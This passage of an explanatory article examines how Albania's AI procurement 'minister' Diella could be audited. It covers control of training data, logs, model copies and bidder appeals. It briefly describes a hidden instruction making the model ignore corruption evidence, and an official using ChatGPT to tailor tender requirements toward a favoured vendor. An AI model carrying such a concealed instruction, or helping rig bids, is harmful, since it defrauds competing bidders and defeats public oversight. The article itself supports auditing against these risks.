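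The more immediate problem is who controls the evidence. AKSHI manages e-Albania, public databases, the state's IT systems and procurement processes, Shehu reports, and it also oversees Diella. It answers directly to Rama, Anliker notes in the Swiss newspaper Neue Zürcher Zeitung. An agency in this position could select the training records, write the model's instructions and decide what an auditor sees. There is no evidence that AKSHI has abused this position with Diella, but an auditor who depended on the agency for all the data might not be able to tell if it had.

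The New York Times article raises the possibility that someone could program an AI minister to ignore certain evidence of corruption. This would be different from a model copying corruption from its training data. A single hidden instruction could cause it even if the training data contained no corrupt records, so checking those records would not be enough to rule it out.

Control may be less concentrated in the new system. Karçanaj is no longer AKSHI's director, the Centralised Purchasing Operator is meant to run the tenders, and the UN's project and procurement agency, UNOPS, has agreed to advise the operator for six months. The government doesn't appear to have announced who will hold the model and its logs.

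### What an outside auditor would need

The government has promised that Diella's decisions will be auditable, but it has not fully explained how Diella will oversee tenders. To carry out the audit described earlier, an outsider would need several things that only the government can provide.

| Needed | Purpose |
|---|---|
| The training records and any documents the model searches | Check for suspect tenders and retrain without them |
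| A log of every request, instruction, model version and piece of advice | Find out whether the model, its instructions or an official favoured a firm |
| Copies of the model and its base model | Run tests without the operator's involvement |
| Written reasons for losing bidders, and an independent body to hear appeals | Let the people who know the market contest a decision |

The records an auditor inspects have to be the ones the developer actually used for training. Before training, the developer could compute a digital fingerprint of the archive, a short code that changes if anyone alters a file, and deposit it with a court or audit office. The agency then couldn't quietly replace the archive. But a fingerprint can't show that the records were honest or complete in the first place. AKSHI also ran some of its tenders under state secrecy, so an auditor would need security clearance to inspect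 them.

Logs matter even if people make every final decision. Suppose a model recommends a winner in 1,000 tenders and officials overrule it in 20. The officials have formally made all 1,000 decisions, but the model's advice has probably shaped most of them. If the log contains only the awards, an auditor who finds that firm A wins too often can't tell whether the model's advice or the officials' own choices were responsible. The log should record each recommendation before an official responds to it.

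The auditor also needs its own copy of the model. If AKSHI or another operator ran the tests, it could use a different version or add an instruction to treat the firms equally. The auditor should still compare the copy's answers with the logs to confirm that it behaves like the version in use.

A losing bidder needs its marks on each criterion, the reasons for them and any advice from the model that the officials relied on, because a total score alone gives it little basis for an appeal. It also needs enough time to appeal before the buyer signs the contract.

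The allegations against AKSHI suggest a weakness in relying on bidders to expose rigged tenders. If a group can threaten competitors into withdrawing their appeals, a formal right to appeal won't do so. An audit office could make such threats less useful by continuing to examine complaints after bidders drop them.

### Gaps in the rules, and the Bellingham case

Albania hopes to join the EU by 2030, but the EU's AI Act does not yet bind it. According to DW, the act classifies systems like Diella as high-risk and requires a person to review and approve their output. DW's description seems too broad, because the list of high-risk uses adopted in 2024 doesn't mention evaluating tenders. Joining the EU would therefore not automatically give bidders everything in the table.

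The United States also has no federal acquisition rule governing how agencies can use AI to evaluate bids, according to Federal News Network's *Industry, legal experts urge FAR Council to set standards for AI* (27 October 2026). The FAR Council oversees the main federal purchasing rules. A losing bidder can still protest an award on ordinary grounds, such as an agency's failure to follow its published criteria. But the bidder may struggle to show that a model caused the error if it doesn't know the agency used one.

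The Bid Lab's *AI Bid Rigging* (2026) reports that a purchasing employee in Bellingham, Washington, asked ChatGPT to write very specific requirements that would favour a particular vendor, which then won the $2.7 million contract. A rule on federal bid evaluation would not have covered this case, because it involved a local government and the drafting of requirements. The Bid Lab sells help with bidding, and its blog post is a brief second-hand account, so the details are less certain than they would be in a court or city record.

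If the account is right, the employee favoured the vendor and used ChatGPT to help put that preference into words. Nothing in the account suggests that ChatGPT had learned from the city's files to prefer the vendor. Comparing a fine-tuned model with its base model would not have revealed the problem, because either might have followed the same request. The evidence was in the employee's prompts, which is another reason to log them.

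The case could still lead to inheritance later. The finished requirements would normally go into the city's archive with the bids and the award, while the prompts might stay in a separate chat history. A model trained only on the archive could then learn to tailor requirements, as it could from the Chinese tenders, and the files would not show that anyone had asked for tailored requirements.
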